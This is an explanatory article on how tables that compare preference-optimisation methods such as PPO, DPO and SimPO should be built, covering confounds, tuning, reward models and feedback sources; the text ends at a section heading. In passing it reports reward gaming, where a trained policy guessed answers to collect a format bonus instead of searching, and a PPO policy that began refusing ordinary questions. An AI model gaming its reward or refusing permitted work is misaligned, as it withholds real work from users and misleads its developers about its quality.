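# Comparing preference-optimisation methods fairly: what a comparison table should report

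## How preference optimisation works and what a comparison can show

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which answers are better. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, after which it continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Preference optimisation is part of post-training, the later phase that turns the network into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and that procedure became standard. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and had not been trained this way.

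Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives. A paper that introduces a method usually compares it with older ones in a table of scores, and surveys gather and classify the results. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) objects that each paper uses its own base models, datasets and tests, which makes comparison across papers unreliable. Li put 51 post-training algorithms into a single code base. Knowing what the methods do to a model helps in judging how much such a table can establish.

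### One prompt, two answers

In an example from the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, someone tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The book gives two possible answers. The warm one acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and choosing one or two points to get across, and then recommends rest. The blunt one tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the warm answer and y₂ is the blunt answer.

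Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the strict sense, takes three steps from here. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a person writes a good answer to the prompt and training makes that answer more probable. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, SFT minimises −log π(y|x), averaged over the examples. π stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. SFT gives the model a text to imitate. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training instead works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

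Next, a labeller reads both answers and picks one, say the warm one. The label records which answer won and nothing about the margin. Labellers also disagree: those who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time. So the standard approach treats a preference as a matter of probability. It gives every answer a score r(x, y) and assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

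P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here exp is the exponential function and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

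Because r cannot be observed directly, the second step of RLHF trains a reward model to estimate it. This is usually a copy of the SFT model, modified to output one number instead of text. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over many labelled pairs, a loss that is small when the reward model scores the winner, y₁, well above the loser, y₂. To get more comparisons from each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at once; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

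The third step trains the policy against the reward model. It looks for the π that makes the following as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expected reward is the average of r(x, y) over the prompts and over answers sampled from π. The reference model π₀ is fixed and is normally the SFT model from the first step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π gives high probability to answers that are improbable under π₀. Other divergences can take its place. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can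 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Two algorithms for this third step are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy, makes those that scored better than expected more probable, and clips its objective so that an update gains nothing by pushing a probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to predict the expected reward. This saves considerable memory, because PPO usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the predictor (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

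### From the objective to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to optimise the same objective without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues' short derivation follows.

Take one prompt x and let the policy put any probability on any answer. The objective is then the average, over answers from π, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum, of the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution:

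πᵣ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting πᵣ into the quantity to be minimised leaves KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals πᵣ. So πᵣ is the optimal policy: the reference model, with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

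A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a warm answer 20% of the time and a blunt one 80% of the time, and the warm answer scores 1 point higher. The optimal policy multiplies the warm answer's odds of 1 to 4 by exp(1/β). Its probability rises to 40% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

For a real model nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. But the definition of πᵣ can be solved for the reward:

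r(x, y) = β log(πᵣ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains contains only policies. Put the model under training, π, in the place of πᵣ, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the label, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ( β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)) )

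with y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. At the start of training π usually equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss, about 0.69. Each update then makes y₁ more probable and y₂ less so, with more weight on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy. The proof assumes that preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it applies to the best possible policy rather than the one a finite training run produces. During training, PPO keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a learned reward model, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so even the most careful comparison of the two changes more than one thing.

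### Three questions

A reader can bring any of three questions to a table of methods:

1. Does changing one component help when everything else stays the same?
2. Which method is best when each gets the same tuning effort?
3. Which complete recipe gives the best model?

Li tested how changing the loss affects DPO by training 20 variants five times each. Every run used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, data, optimiser and learning rate, so only the loss changed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, no variant beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. One variant, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

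That control is tight, but setting β to 0.1 throughout, as Li does, does not keep the strength of the signal the same. In DPO, β multiplies a log-probability ratio for the whole answer. SimPO drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length, so β multiplies an average per token (a word or piece of a word). For a hundred-token answer, the same 0.1 carries a hundredth of the weight it does in DPO, which may explain part of SimPO's deficit. Li's comparison is a fair answer to the component question at those settings, but a poor guide to how SimPO does at its best.

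A comparison of methods needs a separate hyperparameter search for each one. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. They also gave two methods, ORPO and ASFT, a separate SFT stage and a β parameter, which the originals lack. After tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse, and many advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared. ORPO was presented as a method that needs no separate SFT stage, but the version tested here has one. The study therefore ranks the losses well but is less informative for someone who wants to use ORPO as published.

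In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a training recipe by changing the data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts in turn on a 13-billion-parameter model. With DPO held fixed, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. When both methods used the same data, PPO beat DPO on all five datasets tried, by 0.7 points on average. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added another 0.6 points. The recommended recipe combines the best-performing options: synthetic data with separate ratings for each aspect of an answer, PPO and a large reward model.

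The questions are easy to confuse. In the same results, DPO on the best dataset scored 61.0, while PPO on data from the website StackExchange scored 57.3. A table with only those two rows would put DPO 3.7 points ahead, even though PPO won every comparison on equal data in that study. The table would answer the recipe question correctly, since the DPO model is the better choice for someone limited to those two. But it would not show which algorithm is better, because the datasets differ.

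### From a higher score to a better component

Most papers on new methods suggest that because method A scores above method B, A's new component is better than what it replaced. This follows only if several conditions hold.

1. Both methods started from the same model.
2. Both had the same information: preference data, prompts, and whatever went into the reward model.
3. Both received equal tuning.
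4. The gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs.
5. The score measures the quality in question.

And once all that is in place, the new component must be the only remaining difference.

The original DPO paper met only some of these conditions. In its summarisation test, DPO and PPO fine-tuned the same SFT model, and DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. PPO was trained on extra unlabelled prompts that DPO did not use, and Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's β. Both differences probably worked against DPO, so they are unlikely to explain its lead. The dialogue test is much weaker because it does not compare DPO with a working PPO run. The PPO model was somebody else's public release, and no prompt or sampling setting that the team tried made it better than an untuned base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers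 from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They were open about all this.

Borrowed baselines remain common. Every DPO row in the main table of *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) is a released checkpoint, and the paper's appendix says that the methods share test inputs and an evaluator but may differ in training pairs and search effort. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) follows the training set-up of the SimPO paper and takes its baseline models from that paper's public repository. The starting models and data therefore nearly match, but the baselines were tuned before the new method existed.

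The choice of hyperparameters can greatly change how well DPO performs. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO under many combinations of learning rate and β. They scored the results in Elo, the chess rating scale, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. The best combination scored 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. It scored only 176 points (73.3%) above the initial SFT model, so the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but runs DPO at a bad setting can therefore report a large gap even if the new method is no better than DPO.

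In Li's experiments, ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO over five runs each, a gap that most tables would show in bold but that could be noise. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two methods were really equal, was 0.013. Li tested 19 variants against DPO, and with so many tests some will look good by luck, so the threshold for significance was 0.0026, which ORPO missed. ORPO may still be better than DPO, but five runs were too few to tell.

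A maths score may not measure mathematical ability alone, which is easy to overlook because a percentage looks objective. Li's 3-billion-parameter base model got 10.7% on GSM8K when the scoring program required the expected answer format, and 62.9% when it searched the text more leniently for the answer. Under the strict rule, a method that taught only the format would appear to have taught a lot of arithmetic. An AI judge's verdicts can also depend on its instructions. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 preferred a set of DPO summaries to PPO's 47% of the time under one instruction and 54% under another that also asked about conciseness. Human judges preferred them 58% of the time.

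### Three differences and one gap

Grant all five premises except the first two, and suppose a paper contains this table. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Starting checkpoint | Preference pairs | Loss | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | SFT on 10,000 examples | Labelled by people | DPO | 40% |
| New | SFT on 200,000 examples | Labelled by a strong AI model | DPO plus a new term | 48% |

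The table gives only the total gap of eight points, so it can't show how much the new term, the checkpoint and the pairs each contributed. The new term may account for all eight, as the paper's focus on it suggests. The table is equally consistent with the new term adding nothing, the checkpoint adding five points and the pairs adding three, or with the new term lowering the score by three points while the checkpoint adds six and the pairs add five. The checkpoint and the pairs are confounds, meaning further differences between the methods that could themselves explain the result.

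A third row with the old checkpoint, the old pairs and the new loss would help show how much each change contributed to the eight-point gap. If that row also came out at 40%, the new term in the loss would have done nothing for the old set-up. Repeating both existing rows a hundred times would measure the gap very precisely, but would not show what caused it.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) observed that researchers too often propose many changes at once without ablations, which are experiments that remove one change at a time. They noted that sometimes a single change produces the whole improvement.

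### When a component has no single effect

So far the example has assumed that each difference contributes a fixed number of points and that the contributions add up. Often they do not. Here are four invented scores for two components, A and B, in every combination:

| | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 40 | 44 |
| With A | 40 | 52 |

Component A adds nothing without B and eight points with it, so its average effect of four points describes neither case. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it makes any division of credit arbitrary. Adding both components gains 12 points. If A is added first, A contributes nothing and B contributes 12. If B is added first, B contributes four and A contributes eight. Ablations don't solve the problem, because removing A from the full system lowers the score by eight points and removing B lowers it by 12, which comes to 20 points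 of "contribution" in a system that gained 12.

PPO's own history contains a real table of this shape. PPO began as a refinement of an older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), and researchers widely credited its better results to the clipped update. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained a number of extras, such as rescaled rewards and a learning rate that falls over time, which the TRPO code lacked. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination of update rule and extras on simulated robot tasks. For a humanoid body the average rewards were these:

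| | Without the extras | With the extras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO update | 586 | 1030 |
| PPO update | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison sets PPO with its extras against TRPO without them, and PPO wins easily, 806 to 586. When both updates have the extras, TRPO leads by 1,030 to 806, and when neither does, PPO leads by 674 to 586. On another task, a two-legged walker, the two updates were roughly level without the extras, and PPO was ahead with them. The extras improved the scores of both updates in all three tasks tested. These tasks used simulated robots, not language models, so the sizes of the effects do not carry over. But early RLHF systems used PPO, and a table that names only "PPO" leaves out choices that mattered more here than the update rule.

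For language models, model size can play the role of component B, so whether SimPO improves on plain SFT depends on which model is used. In Li's experiments on GSM8K, SimPO scored almost 16 points below SFT at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7% against 54.4%) but more than nine points above it at 7 billion (85.8% against 76.4%).

Those two results differed in training method as well as model size. Li trained the smaller model in full but used LoRA at 7 billion parameters, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. To separate the two explanations, Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model both ways, found almost no difference, and concluded that size was responsible for the reversal. Li calls this a 2×2 design, but one of its four cells is empty because full training at 7 billion parameters was beyond the available hardware.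 The conclusion therefore assumes that LoRA makes as little difference at 7 billion parameters as at 3 billion. Li acknowledges the gap and thinks LoRA is unlikely to explain the reversal, which is reasonable but would need the missing runs to test.

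## The reward model: separate, implicit or a rule

A method with no reward model in its training loss may still use one elsewhere in the pipeline, and a comparison table with a yes-or-no column for the reward model then hides a confound. Preference-optimisation methods are often sorted this way, usually with PPO as having a reward model and DPO as not having one. Lambert defines DPO's family as methods that solve the RLHF problem without ever training an intermediate reward model. That definition is accurate for the training loss but can be badly wrong about the rest of the pipeline.

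### What can supply the score

A separate reward model, such as the one RLHF trains in its second step, is its own network, so developers can reuse it for other policies.

DPO trains no such network, but the policy itself defines a score, called the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

The implicit reward is the reward from the DPO derivation without the β log Z(x) term. If training has made an answer twice as probable as under the reference model, and β is 0.1, the answer's implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. Any policy, including one trained with PPO, has an implicit reward relative to any reference model. DPO is special because its loss uses only this score.

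Both kinds of score rank all the answers to a prompt from worst to best. A pairwise preference model instead reads a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that one beats the other, which matters when labellers disagree systematically. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable for labels pooled across raters, although they adopt it for most of their own analysis.

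Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a pairwise model and then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) has the same target. It samples several answers from the current policy, estimates how often each one beats the others, and raises the probability of those that win often.

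With a rule-based or verifiable reward, a program scores each response. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe. Their program gives a score of 10 if the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one, or if the text obeys a stated constraint, and 0 otherwise. This score replaces r(x, y) in the usual objective, and the divergence penalty stays.

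Policies can exploit rules as well as learned models. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the model to search the web and at one point gave a small bonus for any answer in the required format. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, so they removed the bonus. Their final reward doesn't fit a single category, because a language model grades the answer from 0 to 1 against the known one, while a program withholds any positive reward unless at least two tool calls succeeded.

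A reward can also apply to a whole answer or to each token. Most separate reward models score the finished answer, and PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to that score. The implicit reward gives a value for each token, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. But the DPO loss depends only on the total for each answer, and labellers did not mark individual words as good or bad.

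### DPO with a reward model in its data

The labels "separate" and "implicit" are hardest to apply when a reward model ranks the answers and DPO then trains on the ranked pairs, because the loss contains only an implicit reward but the rankings come from a separate model.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this with nine reward models. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had every reward model score all of them. The top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, with the same draw for every reward model. They then did nine DPO runs that differed only in the reward model used. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. For questions with checkable answers, the table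 also gives each reward model's accuracy at picking a correct answer over an incorrect one.

| Reward model that ranked the pairs | Parameters | Accuracy | Arena score after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 billion | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 billion | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 0.61 | 1189 |
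| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 0.61 | 1172 |

The model scored 1178 before DPO, and each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Someone who used only Nemotron would conclude that DPO does not improve this model. With Athene-RM-70B, DPO closed about three quarters of the gap to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228. A table that listed all nine runs as "DPO, no reward model" would show scores 44 points apart for the same method, with no explanation. Reward model size would not explain the difference, since the largest reward model produced the lowest score.

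An accurate description states that the loss contains an implicit reward and names the reward model that ranked the data. A general-purpose AI model can also rank the data without being trained as a reward model. In Tülu 3, for example, GPT-4o rated the answers used to build the DPO pairs.

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program, but PPO still needs a network to predict the expected reward. Lambert and colleagues got their best results when that network started as a copy of a general reward model. When they added a reward model's scores to the program's rewards, results on GSM8K got worse and average scores became noisier.

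### DPO against PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained with each method on dialogue, safety and programming tasks, and concludes that PPO did better on all three. The strength of the evidence varies a lot between the three.

The dialogue experiment trained Llama 2 7B on a public set of about 170,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. If the methods were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Human raters favoured PPO slightly more clearly, 45 to 29. PPO also scored higher, 0.718 against 0.611, on a reward model that neither method had used in training.

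The main safety table puts PPO at 99.5% safe answers and DPO at 95.8%, but these rows differ in more than the algorithm. The DPO run started from a checkpoint with extra training on safe answers. It also used only those pairs in which one answer was safe and the other was not. The PPO run had neither change. Elsewhere in the paper are closer matches:

| Starting checkpoint and pairs | DPO, safe answers | PPO, safe answers |
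| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain checkpoint, all pairs | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| Extra training on safe answers, all pairs | 71.8% | 99.6% |

PPO's lead on equal terms is therefore much larger than in the main table. The lead disappears when both methods use the filtered pairs. DPO then reaches 95.8% against PPO's 94.9% and is also more helpful, although it seems to have kept its better starting checkpoint. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model learned only about safety from those pairs, so PPO's policy began refusing questions. The result contradicts their claim that PPO wins in all cases.

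The programming results are the most dramatic but the weakest evidence about reward models, because PPO was trained without a learned one. It received 10 points for a program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. The zero suggests that training broke the model, and the search for good DPO settings was narrow, since the team varied only the batch size and, in a side experiment on other tasks, β. For PPO they worked out three improvements: rescaling the training signal, a much larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Without these, PPO scored 18.0% on the easiest problems of another programming set, far below both SFT (38.6%) and a repeated form of DPO (34.2%). With them it scored 44.4%, so whether PPO beat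 the other methods depended on these improvements.

The comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO led by 0.7 points, is better controlled. Both methods started from the same model, and PPO's reward model learned from the pairs that DPO trained on. But PPO also had freshly sampled answers and much more computing, so the lead cannot be attributed to the reward model alone. Larger reward models raised maths scores by up to 5% but barely changed anything else. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, co-author Nathan Lambert concluded from the experiments that variants of the algorithm usually differ less than popular datasets do.

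In Tülu 3, by contrast, PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model on the preference data they had used for DPO and ran PPO on the same prompts. They tried four values of β and two learning-rate warm-up settings for PPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used roughly 14 times as many machine-hours.

Tuning was uneven here too, this time in DPO's favour. The team had chosen its preference data by how well it worked with DPO, and it trained the reward model once without trying to improve it. They accept that more effort might have improved PPO's results. In an earlier round of experiments, the team had also tried six settings of a length-normalised form of DPO, which scored between 46.8 and 57.3, but only two settings of PPO, which scored 54.5 and 55.5. The SFT model they all started from scored 55.7.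 The later comparison does show that, for a team with a well-tuned DPO recipe, a quickly trained reward model and PPO brought no gain and used many times the compute.

### When a separate reward model should help

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward model, because PPO also uses a different optimiser and new samples. That effect might be predictable from theory.

Xu and colleagues argue for PPO with an example in which the preference data don't cover every answer. The reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is minimised when the second answer has probability zero, so a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% is a perfect solution. PPO would not produce this policy, because the divergence penalty would be infinite.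 The example shows that DPO's loss leaves unlabelled answers unconstrained. It is weaker as an argument for PPO, because it depends on the reference model giving the third answer a probability of exactly zero, which language models normally don't do. If the probability is merely tiny, a reward model that scores the third answer extremely highly fits the labelled pair just as well, and PPO would then favour that answer.

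Swamy and colleagues prove this equivalence. DPO in effect searches over scores that are sums of token log-probabilities, with one such score for each policy. If the reward model can express exactly the same set of scores, and both methods reach their optimum, RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy, regardless of which answers the pairs cover. (With a reference model, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best policy.) Training a separate reward model also adds no information about preferences, because it learns about them only from the pairs, and sampling more answers from the policy reveals nothing new about what people like. Yet in the comparisons Swamy and colleagues cite, the two-stage online procedure tends to perform better.

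Their explanation is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is much faster than solving it. On such tasks, a limited set of pairs may be enough to learn a good scorer but not enough to learn a good policy directly, even if the two networks have the same size and design. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple scorer, a far smaller set than all policies.

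To test this, they trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO as the optimiser for both the offline and the online runs, which removes one of the confounds in the PPO studies. The reward models learned from the same data and started from the same SFT checkpoint as the offline policies. They also examined rival explanations, such as better regularisation or the reward model's ability to use a wider range of data, and found evidence against each as a full explanation.

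They argue by elimination, describing their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it, and admit that the other factors may still contribute. Something also has to label the new answers, so the reward model and the new answers are introduced together, and a gain from the combination may not come from the reward model. Ivison and colleagues found that larger reward models helped mainly in maths, which fits the hypothesis, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The Tülu 3 result is harder to reconcile with it, although an untuned reward model may be the reason. If the hypothesis is right, an average over tasks with and without the gap will blur the effect, which is a good reason to report results task by task.

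### Why two reward models' scores cannot be compared

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fix the zero point of the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the zero can even differ from prompt to prompt, because adding a constant C(x) to all of a reward model's scores for prompt x doesn't change the training loss. One reward model may give the warm and the blunt answer 5 and 3, and another may give them −1 and −3. Both pairs of scores imply that the warm answer wins 88% of the time. So if one policy earns 5 from its reward model and another earns −1 from a different one, the two scores can't be compared.

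The same problem affects averages over different prompts. Chang and colleagues scored three preference datasets with a single reward model and found that the preferred answers averaged 17.06, 9.60 and −4.23. They warn against ranking the datasets by these averages, and they trained on prompts from the dataset with the lowest one.

Two policies can be fairly compared using one reward model on the same prompts, because the constants in its scores cancel. But the reward model should be one that neither policy trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model scored the answers it had selected higher than other reward models did, even when all had learned from the same preference data. They also describe two ways to fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. One adds a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, and the other trains the model on labels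 for single answers, such as whether a summary is factual.

The missing zero is harmless during training because Z(x) absorbs it, but the scale of the scores matters. The optimal policy depends on r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.05 restrains the policy much less when a correct answer earns 10 points than when a reward model's typical gap is 2.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

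Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the better answer from labelled pairs. RewardBench, the first public benchmark of this kind, covers chat, safety and reasoning. A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In the table of nine reward models, InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version, 0.63 to 0.60, but the policy trained on the larger model's rankings scored 31 points lower.

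Among those nine models, RewardBench scores and Arena results were negatively correlated. Frick and colleagues built a new benchmark whose scores correlated with the Arena results at 0.77, and accuracy on real human votes best predicted those results. With only nine data points, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for the many measures they compared. Frick and colleagues warn that their results come from DPO on one base model and may not carry over to PPO.

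Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link on more cases because they didn't need human votes. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true human preference and the others as imperfect stand-ins. For each pair, they measured the share of the achievable improvement that a policy kept when trained on the stand-in. The rank correlation between the stand-in's accuracy and this share was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several sampled answers, and 0.61 with PPO. Stand-ins of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. Flipped labels are random errors, and real reward models probably have more systematic ones, so the link may be weaker in practice.

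Accuracy doesn't measure how much a reward model's mistakes will affect training, because it counts them all equally, while training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model ranks 95 of 100 benchmark pairs correctly but gives very high scores to answers with ten headings. If few benchmark answers look like that, the flaw hardly lowers its accuracy, but a policy trained on its scores will soon produce ten headings for everything. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in random seeds. On data similar to their training data, the models' accuracies varied by about a percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them widened the disagreement further.

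A reward model can also be good on some prompts and poor on others. Chang and colleagues tried a more varied prompt set for their final stage, but their reward model could not score the responses reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Training with the same reward model on simpler prompts raised the win rate on a set of difficult requests from 83.1% to 89.1%. The reward model's benchmark score would have been the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference.

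### What a table must state

For each run, a table should give the type of reward in the objective, the identity and size of any model that supplied scores or rankings, what that model learned from, and where in the pipeline it was used. Pipelines with several stages need a row for each stage. Rufus-Air, for example, has seven reinforcement learning stages with rewards from programs, AI graders and a reward model. Filled in for four runs from this section, the entries look like this:

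| Run | Reward in the objective | Scoring model and size | Its training data | Where it is used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lambert and colleagues, DPO stage | Implicit | GPT-4o, size undisclosed | Undisclosed | Rates answers before training |
| Lambert and colleagues, RLVR stage | Rule: correct answer or constraint met | Reward model, 8 billion | The 8-billion model's DPO preference data | Starting weights of PPO's reward predictor |
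| Xu and colleagues, PPO on CodeContests | Rule: program passes all tests | None | None | – |
| Chang and colleagues, final stage | Separate, one score per answer | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | Its developer's preference data | Scores each new answer during training |

A yes-or-no column would mark only the last of these as having a reward model, although a model's judgement shaped three of the four.

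## Feedback: who gives it, in what form and how pairs are built

Comparison tables often have one column for feedback, with entries such as "human", "AI" or "pairs". "Human" says who judged the answers and "pairs" says what the judgements looked like, so two methods with the same entry can still differ a great deal. The column merges four things:

- the source of the judgements, which may be people, a general-purpose AI model, a reward model or an answer key
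- the format, such as a choice between two answers, a ranking of several, a rating, or a thumbs up or down
- the author of the answers, which may be the policy, another model or a person
- the rule that turns raw judgements into training examples

Suppose GPT-4 rates the warm answer from the earlier example 8 out of 10 and the blunt one 6, and a developer runs DPO with the warm answer as the winner. The source of the feedback is an AI model and its format is a rating, although DPO trains on a pair. Ratings of 8 and 7 would have produced the same pair, so choosing the winner by the higher rating discards the size of the gap.

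### Labels from a model of human taste

Feedback does not always fit the label "human" or "AI". In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO), Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and sampled five answers to each from the policy. PairRM, a pairwise preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, then compared the answers. No person read them, but PairRM is designed to imitate human judges.

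Wu and colleagues describe PairRM's training data as human preferences and stress that SPPO needs no supervision from GPT-4 or other stronger models. But PairRM's Hugging Face page (*PairRM*, 2023) lists six training datasets, including UltraFeedback and one with "synthetic" in its name. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. Although SPPO never queried GPT-4, some of GPT-4's judgements therefore reached it through PairRM. The most useful table entry is "PairRM" followed by its training data.

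The source of feedback is easy to get wrong. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that sensibly separates the form of feedback from its source, mistakenly gives UltraFeedback as an example of human ratings.

Some methods label pairs without anyone comparing the answers. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier self-play method that pairs a human-written answer with one from the policy and always labels the human-written one the winner. A table should state that rule instead of calling the feedback human.

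### How often people and AI labellers agree

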